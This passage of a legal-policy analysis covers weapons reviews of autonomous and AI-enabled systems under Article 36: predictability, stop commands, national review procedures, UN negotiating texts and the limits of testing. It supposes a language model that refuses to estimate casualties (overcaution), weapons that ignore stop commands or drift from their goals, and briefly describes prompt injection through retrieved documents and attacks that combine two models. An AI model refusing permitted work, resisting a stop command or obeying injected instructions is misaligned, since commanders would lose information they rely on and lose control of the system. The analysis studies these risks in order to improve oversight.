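No rule sets a limit on how much a system's behavior may drift. The ICRC's closest example is drone swarms, in which the drones may together behave in ways that none of them would alone. The ICRC says predictions about a swarm have to rely on probability distributions tied to the conditions it is expected to meet. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate a swarm's effects, and concludes that swarms that use machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

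Probabilistic behavior alone cannot be the problem, since artillery shells also scatter around the aiming point. Crews plan for that scatter using patterns engineers have measured. The ICRC's concern is stronger where nobody has measured how the swarm behaves in the conditions it will meet. Wood adds that people can make a system more predictable through its design, its rules for engaging targets and the choice of munition. For example, a time limit and a geographic boundary that the learned software cannot override would contain the effects of drift without preventing it. The reviewer would then have to check how reliably those limits hold.

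### Stopping an attack: Article 57(2)(b)

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The most important disposition here is how the system responds to a stop command. The rule's effect is less clear when the software detects civilians whom no person has seen. Because the duty falls on people, the problem arguably does not become "apparent" until the system alerts someone, so reviewers have a reason to check whether the system gives such alerts.

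The ICRC concludes that designers must let users monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene, and deactivate it in time. Weapons without these features would need an effective way to destroy or neutralize themselves, and a backup that deactivates them. The Protocol does not spell out these requirements, and other weapons do not always meet them. A gun crew cannot recall an artillery shell, for instance, but that does not make artillery unlawful. However, if a commander could feasibly use a weapon that lets her intervene and so reduces civilian harm, the duty to take precautions may require her to choose it.

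A weapon that sometimes fails to respond to its stop command creates a different risk. A commander may approve an attack near a road expecting to be able to call it off if a bus appears. If the command fails one time in twenty and nobody has told her, she has misjudged the attack. The Protocol sets no minimum success rate. The reviewer needs to know how often the command works and how quickly, including when the enemy is jamming the radio link. If it is too unreliable to count on, the commander should assess the attack as if she could not stop it.

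### Refusals and the limits of a legal review

A system's tendency to refuse orders is harder to connect to the Protocol. IHL restricts attacks but does not oblige anyone to carry them out, so a system that declines lawful orders is usually ineffective rather than unlawful. Buchan excludes both ethical questions and technical questions about a weapon's efficiency from an Article 36 review. On his reading, reviewers can normally leave such refusals to the officials who buy the system and the commanders who use it.

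A refusal can still have legal consequences if it removes a precaution. For example, a planning staff might rely on a language model to estimate civilian casualties. If the model declined some requests because they mention killing civilians, the staff would lose information they had planned to use in deciding whether a strike was proportionate. A reviewer should know about this tendency and might require another way to make the estimate.

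In most cases, the law also does not cover the opposite failure, in which a system carries out an unlawful order. With a rifle, the duty to disobey falls on the soldier, and the Protocol does not require any weapon to refuse orders. Nor must states analyze every possible misuse. Whether to build in refusals is therefore mainly a matter of policy or ethics. It becomes a legal matter if the armed forces rely on the refusal as a safeguard, for example by dropping a human check because the system is supposed to reject strikes on hospitals. The ICRC does not accept that a technical feature alone fulfills the duty to take precautions.

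The table applies these readings to five behaviors.

| Behavior | Rule engaged | Fact a reviewer must know | Legal matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned target recognition | Article 51(4)(b) | What the system mistakes for a target, and how often, in each expected setting | Yes |
| Refusing a lawful order | Usually none | Whether a refusal could remove a precaution | Usually military performance |
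| Failing to refuse an unlawful order | Usually none for the system; the people involved remain responsible | Whether the forces rely on refusal as a safeguard | Usually policy or ethics |
| Ignoring a stop command | Article 57(2)(b) | How often and how quickly the system stops, including under jamming | Yes |
| Goal drift | Article 51(4)(c) | How far targets, area and duration can depart from the order | Yes, if it leads to strikes the commander did not assess; otherwise military performance |

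### How reliable is reliable enough?

States have not agreed on a numerical reliability threshold for any of these behaviors, though they have agreed on numerical limits for other weapons. As the ICRC notes, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows a munition to carry at most nine explosive submunitions, each of which must be built to find and strike one object. Unlike the number of submunitions, which an inspector can count, a recognition error rate varies with the surroundings.

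Even a constant error rate would have very different effects in different places. Suppose a weapon recognizes 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 50 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would select, on average, about 50 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles. In a town with 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would select about 5 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, so four out of five strikes would hit civilians. The weapon would satisfy a 99% accuracy rule in both places.

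Wood makes a related argument in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. He writes that even a rifle has no single reliability score, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice. He proposes asking how reliable a system is for a given task and user. This fits how the law works, but it leaves the reviewer with many figures and no rule for deciding which are good enough.

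Human performance is one possible standard. In his 2025 article, Wood suggests that an autonomous weapon should recognize uniforms at least about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation. But human performance varies with the situation. People are judged legally on the information reasonably available to them, so an infantryman in a trench is expected to notice a wounded enemy whom the pilot of a fast aircraft could not see. Errors also differ in scale, because a flaw in a model can affect every weapon that runs it, while one soldier's misunderstanding affects that soldier's decisions.

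In an earlier article, Wood argues for comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, rather than comparing machines directly with people. His comparison is closer to the choice a commander faces, but it requires comparable data on civilian harm from both groups. It also leaves open what to do if both groups perform badly.

When several factors are combined into one score, the result can depend on who does the scoring. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a minimum score for human control, not reliability. A hypothetical network-defense system with a public legal review, logged actions and a kill switch scored about 0.91, enough to pass against mixed targets but not wholly civilian ones. Three independent raters then all scored the same system below the threshold. If raters disagree this much about a system described on paper,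 a reviewer could not safely base an approval on the score.

International discussions have not settled the matter. *The interpretation and application of international humanitarian law*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that participants agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons but still differ over how. When they propose measures to protect civilians, they often do not specify whether a legal rule requires those measures. UNIDIR has since published realistic scenarios for states to work through, which it introduced in *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026).

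### The ICRC's predictability requirement

The ICRC requires that people be able to predict and limit a weapon's effects, rather than proposing an error rate. It set out this requirement in a position paper first published in October 2025 and reissued with minor updates in 2026. The requirement applies to the reviewer and again to the commander each time she uses the weapon.

Before activating an autonomous weapon, the commander must assess every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it remains active. She must allow for foreseeable changes, such as civilians returning to a village. To do this, she has to understand what the sensors measure, what the target profile includes, how the weapon might malfunction, and how it reacts to enemy deception. The ICRC compares this with precision-guided bombs, whose users need to know whether a bomb relies on GPS or a laser to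 judge how jamming or smoke will affect it.

The ICRC calls using a weapon without this understanding "tantamount to blind firing". If the design makes understanding impossible, the ICRC considers the weapon indiscriminate by nature, and a reviewer should reject it. If the weapon can be understood only in some settings, a commander who uses it in any other setting commits an indiscriminate attack. A weapon that made few mistakes in tests could therefore still be unlawful if nobody could predict when it would make another.

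The part about prediction follows fairly directly from Article 51(4), because a commander cannot direct a weapon or limit its effects if she has no idea what it will do. But the ICRC's wording is demanding, since no commander can foresee every strike in detail. Elsewhere, the paper refers to effects that people can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Wood would ask only whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. The ICRC also concedes that states disagree about which limits existing law imposes, which is one reason it wants a new treaty.

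The demand for an explanation is easier to dispute. Wood points out in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that military dogs and human soldiers are opaque too, yet can be highly reliable. Armed forces trust them based on training and experience, without fully understanding how their brains work. If the Protocol requires only prediction, a reviewer could approve an image classifier that nobody can fully explain, provided that tests covered the conditions in which the state expects to use it. Under the ICRC's standard, the reviewer would also need an explanation of how the classifier produces its results.

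## How do published national procedures deal with autonomy and learning?

Governments that review weapons have published few instructions for judging software that learns. Australia has gone furthest by adding a step that examines whether targeting software can work within the targeting rules. The United States requires new testing when machine learning changes a weapon, but this requirement is in a policy on autonomy, separate from the basic legal review. Britain gives its military lawyers the test data but doesn't specify what they should ask about learned behavior. None of these procedures includes a question about when a system will refuse an instruction, and they deal with changing goals only indirectly.

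### Australia's functional review

In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Colonel Copeland described the Australian Defence Force's newly revised guide to legal reviews. The guide is internal, so his description is the main public account of it. Part I defines terms, outlines the process and assigns responsibilities. Part II takes legal officers through the traditional steps and Australia's obligations under international law. The new Part III adds legal analysis for emerging technology, including autonomous weapons, and draws on Copeland's functional review.

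The functional review examines a weapon's software, including any AI, and asks whether it can perform targeting functions in compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Lawyers may carry it out before the traditional steps. If engineers have added AI to a weapon that is already in service, it comes afterward. Copeland leaves states free to design their own version but suggests eight elements:

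- identify the IHL rules that govern the function;
- identify the standard of compliance that the function must meet to be lawful;
- identify the operational context in which the system will perform it;
- obtain the relevant technical, functional and performance data;
- analyze the legal risk in each context where the state intends to use the system;
- determine how much human control is needed to keep the use lawful;
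- confirm who is responsible for what;
- identify any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that create legal risk.

Suppose Australia added recognition software to an armed drone to find mobile missile launchers. The main rules would be distinction and the duty to verify targets. The lawyers would have to decide how certain an identification must be, then list the settings in which the drone will fly, such as open desert and a coastal highway. Test data might show that the software finds launchers equally well in both settings but also mistakes long fuel tankers for launchers, and that these tankers are rare in the desert and common on the highway. The reviewer could then approve autonomous attacks in the desert, require an operator to confirm each target on the highway, and name the officer who decides which mode to use.

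Copeland wants engineers to test a weapon's functions in hypothetical scenarios that match its expected use and vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. He writes that such tests may show that a system can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. The reviewer is therefore examining how software tends to act across situations, which is very close to asking about a behavioral disposition, though Copeland does not use that term.

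The compliance standard is the hardest element to apply. Copeland tells lawyers to identify a standard but does not supply one, and states have not agreed on any numerical threshold. Two reviewers could therefore apply all eight steps to the same data on fuel tankers and reach opposite conclusions. The method at least requires each reviewer to write down the standard used, so others could see where they disagreed.

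The eight elements do not include refusals. The functional review covers only functions that the targeting rules regulate, so it would not normally examine a drone's refusal to carry out lawful attacks. However, it could examine a language model's refusal to estimate civilian casualties, because those estimates are used to judge proportionality.

Goal drift is also missing from the list. The closest element is the operational context, which could include mission length. A reviewer who listed six-hour patrols as an expected use would need scenarios of that length, which might reveal that a drone gradually departs from its orders. If the context covered only terrain and weather, the reviewer could approve the same drone after a series of ten-minute tests.

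### Copeland's three stages

Copeland also proposes spreading the review over a weapon's whole life. In the *informative* stage, lawyers tell the people who will design and develop the system what the state's legal obligations are. In the *determinative* stage, which includes the traditional steps, they decide whether the weapon is lawful, and they do so before anyone uses it in armed conflict. In the *governance* stage, they monitor whether it remains lawful while forces use it.

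The informative stage could be especially useful for software that learns, because much of its behavior depends on the training data. If lawyers warned the drone's developers early that fuel tankers would be a problem, the developers could collect thousands of images of tankers before training the model. If the warning came after training, they might have to build a new dataset and repeat the tests. The governance stage would help with unforeseen problems, such as the software mistaking a new type of civilian truck for a launcher, but only if units in the field reported such mistakes to the lawyers.

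Copeland writes that states "may" adopt the three stages. In his summary of the Australian guide, he links Part III to the functional review but does not mention that the guide also adopts the stages. An Australian Department of Defence instruction, released under a freedom of information request, already requires staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point in studying, developing or acquiring a weapon. The lawyers must review any new or "materially modified" weapon before it enters service.

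### The trial and Australia's 2026 policy

Copeland wrote in March 2024 that the Australian Defence Force planned to trial the functional review over the next 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended between March 2025 and March 2026. It would be useful to know how many systems went through the review, whether lawyers could get the performance data, and whether the extra step ever changed a decision.

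Australia's main recent statement on military AI, the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), does not mention a functional review or a trial. It requires staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI in a weapon system. The lawyers then determine whether an Article 36 review is necessary and at what stage or stages. Australia may still use the functional review, since a short policy covering everything from logistics to weapons need not describe the lawyers' methods. But because the policy omits it, outsiders cannot tell whether the functional review worked.

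Some of the policy's requirements bear on learned behavior. The policy applies to all AI technologies, expressly including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. AI must perform reliably "against well-defined use cases" and resist interference. Designers must make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias where they can reasonably anticipate it. For each system, a named "Accountable Officer" must document and accept the risks and limitations, and pass this information on before handing over responsibility.

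These requirements fit a drone that looks for launchers better than a language model that staff might ask almost anything. The department would first have to define which uses of the language model it wants to approve. If someone had then found that the model sometimes declines to estimate casualties and recorded this as a limitation, a commander could learn of it from the handover documents. The policy does not require anyone to look for refusals or changes in a system's goals.

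### The United States

The American rules that deal most directly with learning are in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing to show that a weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the system's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, it must be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

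The 2023 directive also guards against some forms of goal drift. Weapons must complete their engagements within a period and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and within other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A drone sent to attack radars on one ridge should stop or get operator input before it attacks vehicles in the next valley. The rule helps less if the drone stays on the ridge but switches to a type of target the commander didn't intend, unless the operators also set limits on target types.

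The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and to check both times that a legal review has taken place. The same officials therefore see both the technical evidence and the legal advice. But the directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, such as tools that only recommend targets.

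The US government described at least two stages of legal review in a statement on cyber weapons, reproduced in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from NATO's cyber defense center (CCDCOE). Lawyers first evaluate whether the law of war would prohibit any use of a new weapon. Later, they review specific operations that use it. They apply the targeting rules mainly at the later stage, when they know the target and its surroundings but may have little time to study how the software behaves.

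The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* gives a legal reason for this division. It states that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind people and that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations, even if its software can determine facts such as whether an object matches a target description. An American reviewer would therefore be more likely to ask for the software's error rates than to ask, as Copeland does, whether the software complies with the targeting rules.

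The American approach could produce more evidence about learned behavior than Australia's because Directive 3000.09 requires retesting. However, it has no explicit step in which a lawyer determines which uses of the weapon the results would permit. The directive also has no test for refusals. It requires that operators be able to deactivate a weapon, but this does not establish whether the weapon will carry out a lawful order.

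### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) is one of the clearest published descriptions of how a review proceeds. Under the procedure it describes, military lawyers from the navy, army and air force review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the finished equipment enters service. The lawyers work in a unit outside the three services' chains of command, and two of them must sign each piece of advice.

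The scope includes a good deal of AI. The ministry lists target acquisition equipment and "software used for processing target data" among items that need review, so Britain would probably review a program that ranks targets even if a person makes the final decision. New uses of existing equipment may also need review. If the lawyers decide that an item falls outside Article 36, they record that decision in a "non-review". The ministry's example is a new tactical radio.

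Lawyers are entitled to all relevant documents as soon as they become available, including trial results, live firing data and computer modeling. They list this material in the footnotes of their advice. The procurement team then checks whether the lawyers have understood the technology. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but the team also wants to buy the product. Lawyers without technical training may find it hard to challenge the team's explanation of why a model failed some tests.

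The 2016 procedure contains no questions about learned behavior, refusals or changing goals. It does require further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, which on its face would cover a retrained model. A British lawyer could also use the right to documents to ask for the results of any refusal tests, but how much the lawyer learns depends on what they think to request.

In November 2024, the ministry added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It covers the full life cycle of AI systems across defense, including data, model development and verification, which the 2016 statement does not discuss. It also creates senior posts with responsibility for AI. The directive supplements the legal review. It may be most useful to reviewers as a source of records, because lawyers can ask to see the evidence it requires engineers to collect.

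A UK proposal at the UN in September 2026 came closer to the subject of dispositions. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, the UK delegate proposed that a system's "performance, behaviour and outputs" should be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. This was a drafting suggestion for an international text and did not change British reviews, but it shows that at least one government with an established review process thinks decision-makers need to understand a system's behavior.

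### Other states

Several European procedures are older than modern machine learning. The ICRC's 2006 guide cites a Dutch ministerial decision from 1978, a Swedish ordinance from 1994 and a Norwegian directive from 2003. These instruments mostly set up committees and specify which projects must be submitted to them. Norway's definition of a weapon includes its "functional parts", which might cover targeting software. Sweden's review body can urge the authority responsible for a project to alter the design, consider an alternative or limit how forces use the weapon. These powers would be useful against a harmful learned tendency, but the instruments include no method for finding one.

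Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency has been more specific than Sweden's ordinance. At a 2018 event reported in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), he said that nobody can make autonomous weapons perfectly predictable. He called for extensive testing and competent operators, and said a state should at least understand what such a weapon could do. His position would let a reviewer approve a system with some uncertain behavior, but he was speaking as an expert, not announcing a Swedish rule.

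The Netherlands and Switzerland have contributed mainly on scope, through a joint 2017 paper on which components belong to a weapon. The paper helps a reviewer decide whether to examine targeting software, but not what to ask about it. Belgium has a broad rule on changes. Lieutenant Van Hoofstat, explaining the Belgian view on an ICRC blog, said that reviews cover every weapon not yet in the country's arsenal, and existing weapons if a modification, such as an added accessory, alters their function. Retraining a model can alter a weapon's function without adding any part, so the rule could apply to it, although his example suggests that the rule was written with hardware in mind.

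Like the United States, Israel reviews weapons as a matter of national policy, but it does not appear to have published a procedure as detailed as Britain's. This matters more for Israel than for most states because its forces have used AI-supported targeting on a large scale.

Even less is public about China and Russia. Both are parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds them, and Russia says it complies, but neither appears to have published a procedure for reviewing AI. China addressed learning in a 2018 position paper for the GGE, which listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. One was "evolution", meaning that a device learns from its environment and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations. Another was that nobody could stop the device once it had started. Few real weapons would meet this definition, which was meant for negotiations. The paper does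 not indicate how a Chinese reviewer would examine a system that learns but can be stopped.

The table compares the most detailed national texts.

| Text | Learned behavior | Refusal | Changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's revised guide (2024), as Copeland describes it | Yes, for software that performs targeting functions | No specific question | No specific question |
| Australia's AI policy (2026) | Indirectly, through reliability and bias | No | No |
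| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Yes, through testing and retesting | No | Partly: the weapon must stop or consult the operator if it cannot keep within set limits |
| UK statement on reviews (2016) | No specific question, but lawyers receive trial data | No | No specific question, but any change in capability requires further review |

### The expert meetings and the "Good Practices"

Governments have also compared their methods in private. Britain hosted the first international forum on weapons reviews in 2015, with fourteen states as the main participants. Australia organized a series of meetings on autonomous weapons, starting in Sydney in March 2023.

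For the first Sydney meeting, researchers collected what states had written about legal reviews in their submissions to the UN talks between 2013 and 2023. Sanders and Cavdarski report in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) that states' positions had barely developed over that period. The researchers drew 18 discussion points from the submissions, and participants from governments, universities and industry expanded these into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice".

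Participants at the meeting also identified difficulties that autonomy creates for existing methods. Reviewers need more information than they normally seek about the setting in which forces will use the weapon. The review is also harder to separate from the legal advice that commanders receive during operations, because the system or its surroundings may change after deployment. Participants also asked which modifications should lead to another review. All of these difficulties apply to learned behavior, but Sanders and Cavdarski do not list refusals among the challenges.

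Copeland chaired the second Sydney meeting, in April 2024. Experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the summary of the meeting's report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024), government experts spent the first day describing their national practices. The discussion produced eight themes, including the role of industry, the security of autonomous weapons, shared definitions, and the need to bring several disciplines into a review. A third meeting followed in Geneva in March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), governments again presented their practices, with particular attention to autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

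The planned result of this work is *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. Goussac and Liivoja described it as forthcoming in an August 2025 post for the Lieber Institute; Copeland, Jevglevskaja, Sanders and Renato Wolf are their co-authors. It does not appear to have come out since. In the post, Goussac and Liivoja advise states to make the review part of the wider process for developing and buying equipment. They say that if the lawyers find the normal use of a system unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favor of using it, but that decision-makers can still reject a system whose use is lawful on technical, ethical or policy grounds.

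This advice could cover refusals, which decision-makers could then weigh alongside the legal advice even when the refusals raise no legal issue. The preview does not set out any tests for finding refusals.

The meetings show that several governments take the problem seriously, but they are weaker evidence that states agree on a solution. Copeland devised the functional review, described its place in the Australian guide and chaired the 2024 meeting. Several of his past co-authors wrote the meeting reports and are writing the *Good Practices*. The eight countries in Sydney were "like-minded", in the report's words, and did not include China, India, Israel, Russia or Turkey.

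### What the Group of Governmental Experts has agreed

The GGE includes governments that the Sydney meetings did not, and it works by consensus, so its wording tends to be more general. Liivoja's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, published by the Lieber Institute, recounts the early debate. The states that spoke most about legal reviews at first also firmly opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons, so supporters of a ban suspected that reviews were a way to avoid one. Liivoja thinks the choice between reviews and new rules was a false one, because a state would also need reviews to apply a new treaty.

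In 2019, the states party to the underlying convention endorsed eleven guiding principles. Principle (e) repeats most of Article 36 but ties the duty to "States' obligations under international law", which accommodates countries outside the Protocol. The principle does not mention autonomy or learning, or explain how to conduct a review.

According to advice added in the GGE's 2023 report, reviews must seek to assess whether forces can use an autonomous weapon in compliance with international law. They should consider, among other things, the weapon's technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of targets. A reviewer could rely on "technical performance" to request a model's error rates in different settings. Because the list is open-ended, a reviewer could also ask about refusals or drift, but is not required to.

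Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft of December 2025, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This is the closest the draft came to a rule on goal drift. The rule would apply if a drone extended its own search area from one valley to the next. It would be harder to apply if the drone kept its official parameters but gradually began to favor trucks over radars, both permitted targets. The draft placed the rule among the measures for human control, separately from the text on legal reviews.

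The part on reviews said that states "should" conduct them, and should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It called for testing that included realistic simulations. Acheson (2026) recorded concern in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the draft framed legal reviews as recommendations, since they are already compulsory for parties to the Protocol.

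A further draft in July 2026 was more detailed about performance. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for targeting functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC considered these requirements essential and urged states to keep them.

States were still arguing over this language in the final week. Australia and Singapore wanted a word such as "adequately" before "predictable", so that the text would not seem to demand perfect prediction. Mexico and Ukraine wanted to keep realistic simulations, while Britain thought them unnecessary where other evidence could establish how a weapon would perform. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair presented a revision on September 3 that changed the requirement from ensuring that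 people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits to ensuring only that they can. Another transcript shows that Chile complained that the revision no longer gave explainability the same status as predictability, reliability and traceability.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, and sent it to that November's review conference. Shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate counted paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among the provisions expressed as "must", which is firmer than the "should" of December 2025. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, accepted the word only on the understanding that each state conducts reviews in accordance with its own obligations. It also denied that the report reflected settled customary law. Ukraine had taken a different view earlier that week. It called weapons reviews an emerging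 standard of international law and pointed out that some non-parties have effective procedures while some parties have none.

Turkey also commented on the rule about mission parameters, which remained in the text discussed that evening. It said the rule does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters that a person has already authorized. This reading is reasonable, since otherwise the rule would ban most autonomous functions. But under this reading, the rule would do little to limit drift if the authorized parameters were very broad.

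The report's definition of an autonomous weapon could affect weapons reviews more than its paragraph on those reviews. The definition covers weapons and other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target without a person intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a component might count as part of a weapon system merely because it could feed information into the targeting process. States might then have to review sensors and analytical software that are not themselves weapons or means of warfare. Sari says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

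### Published procedures, unpublished reviews

All of this evidence concerns how states plan to conduct reviews. Governments almost never publish a completed review, and Copeland wrote in 2024 that there was even less evidence of state practice for autonomous weapons than for conventional ones. The British ministry explains that reviews deal with classified material about how weapons perform. An enemy could learn from a released review which camouflage defeats a drone's recognition software.

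Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that states can build confidence without publishing the results of their reviews. They suggest that governments share how they conduct reviews, when in a system's life they do so, and which standards they apply. Britain has published a good deal about timing and process, and Copeland has done the same for Australia's method. The standards are much harder to find, and none of the national texts compared here gives an error rate, or any other measure of learned behavior, at which a reviewer would have to reject a system.

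Without access to completed reviews, outsiders also cannot tell how lawyers use their powers. British reviewers list the evidence they received in footnotes, so even a heavily redacted review of a targeting program would show whether they had seen results from more than one kind of terrain. A list of the systems that went through Australia's functional review, with the conditions lawyers attached, would show whether the new step changes decisions.

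## How much can testing establish about learned behavior?

A reviewer has to rely on tests because training leaves no readable rule for what a system will do. A programmer who writes targeting software by hand might include a line that makes it ignore any object shorter than four meters, and a reviewer could read that line. Training instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the software's answers on the training examples are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the software can print the weights, but none of them specifies what the software will do when a fuel tanker appears at dusk. Richard and colleagues note that even the developers of the most advanced models cannot interpret the models' inner workings, so they mainly observe how a model responds to selected inputs.

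### What a clean test record shows

Suppose engineers show a recognition system 300 civilian vehicles and it never mistakes one for a tank. That could be luck, so its true error rate may still be above zero. If the system errs with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, or 1% for 300 trials. A system that erred 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a mistake only about once in twenty attempts, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

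Stronger claims require many more trials. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support one below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, they need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support a claim of "below 1%". Even a 1% rate may be too high. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, a number that US forces have reached within weeks, it would mean 130 mistaken strikes.

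The bound is also an average over the mix of conditions the engineers tested. A reviewer who wants to approve a drone for only some settings needs a separate figure for each. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 24 combinations. At 300 clean trials each, the engineers would need 7,200 trials to support "below 1%" in all of them.

A computer can run 7,200 images through a classifier in minutes, but flying 7,200 live sorties for one review is impractical. Test data are even scarcer when a person is part of the system. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testers can recruit tens of participants at best for most systems. If 30 officers each handle one case without a mistake, the upper bound on their failure rate is still about 10%. Simulation could in principle make up the shortfall, but Helmer,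 of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, said in 2024 that nobody could yet do this in a validated way.

Testing the software alone doesn't solve this problem. Helmer and colleagues give the example of a system whose algorithm is 95% reliable but whose users struggle to correct its mistakes. That system may perform worse in practice than a system with a 90% reliable algorithm whose users catch more errors.

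### When the arithmetic does not hold

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that nobody is trying to make the system fail, and that testers can recognize a failure. These assumptions are all hard to satisfy when testing learned behavior for use in war.

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each. If the system always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add nothing, and the engineers effectively have 30 trials and an upper bound of 10%. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the bound is roughly 5.5%. The engineers can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures,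 because they can't see whether failures cluster. A cautious reviewer would therefore count only the scenarios.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The paper adds that varied training data is not enough. If developers train a model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing.

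A change in operating conditions can greatly increase a system's error rate. Suppose a system errs on 0.5% of vehicles in summer and 20% in snow. If a quarter of its use is in snow, its overall error rate is about 5.4%, more than ten times the summer figure. More summer tests would make the engineers more confident in the 0.5% figure without revealing the errors in snow. A reviewer can limit approval to the conditions in the test plan. That works for snow, which any commander can see, but not for a change that nobody thought to list, such as a new model of civilian truck.

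Random tests estimate how often a system fails by chance, but an enemy can make it fail much more often. Suppose one roof pattern in 10,000 makes the software mistake a house for a missile launcher. Engineers who test 300 random patterns have about a 3% chance of finding it. An enemy who discovers the pattern could paint it on every house near its real launchers, and the software would mistake all of those houses for launchers.

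An enemy has more ways to attack systems that read text. Richard and colleagues describe instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent retrieves, which the model may follow as if they came from its user. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time with either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. Testers who examined each model separately would have missed most of the danger.

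Finally, testers need to know what counts as a correct answer. This is easy for a photograph of a tank but much harder for a judgment about whether civilian harm would be excessive, since two competent officers may disagree. Software testers call this the oracle problem. One workaround is to have another language model grade the answers, but Richard and colleagues found serious weaknesses in the research on such judges. In the first benchmark that compared model judges with expert ratings of AI agents' work, no judge did well on every type of task. Verdicts also changed when researchers reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning. Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges are better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

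### The assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues examined how far these problems affect existing military practice. They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct testing and evaluation practices. They also interviewed a dozen people who work in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices about the system being tested. They compared these with seven properties of AI agents, such as persistent memory and the ability to delegate tasks, and concluded that these properties weaken all eight assumptions.

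Two of the assumptions concern change over time. One is that the system's objective stays fixed, and the other is that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. The table lists the other six.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How AI agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behavior | They can sort possible behavior into classes and test an example of each | An agent composes its own series of steps, so two similar requests can lead to very different actions |
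| Known inputs | They know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources while it runs |
| Fixed connections | The system will use the tools and databases it had during testing | The set of tools and subordinate agents can grow after certification |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step shapes the next, and memory can link one trial to another |
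| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents send each other free-form text that no tester supplied |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Opaque reasoning, delegation and speed leave the person less able to do so |

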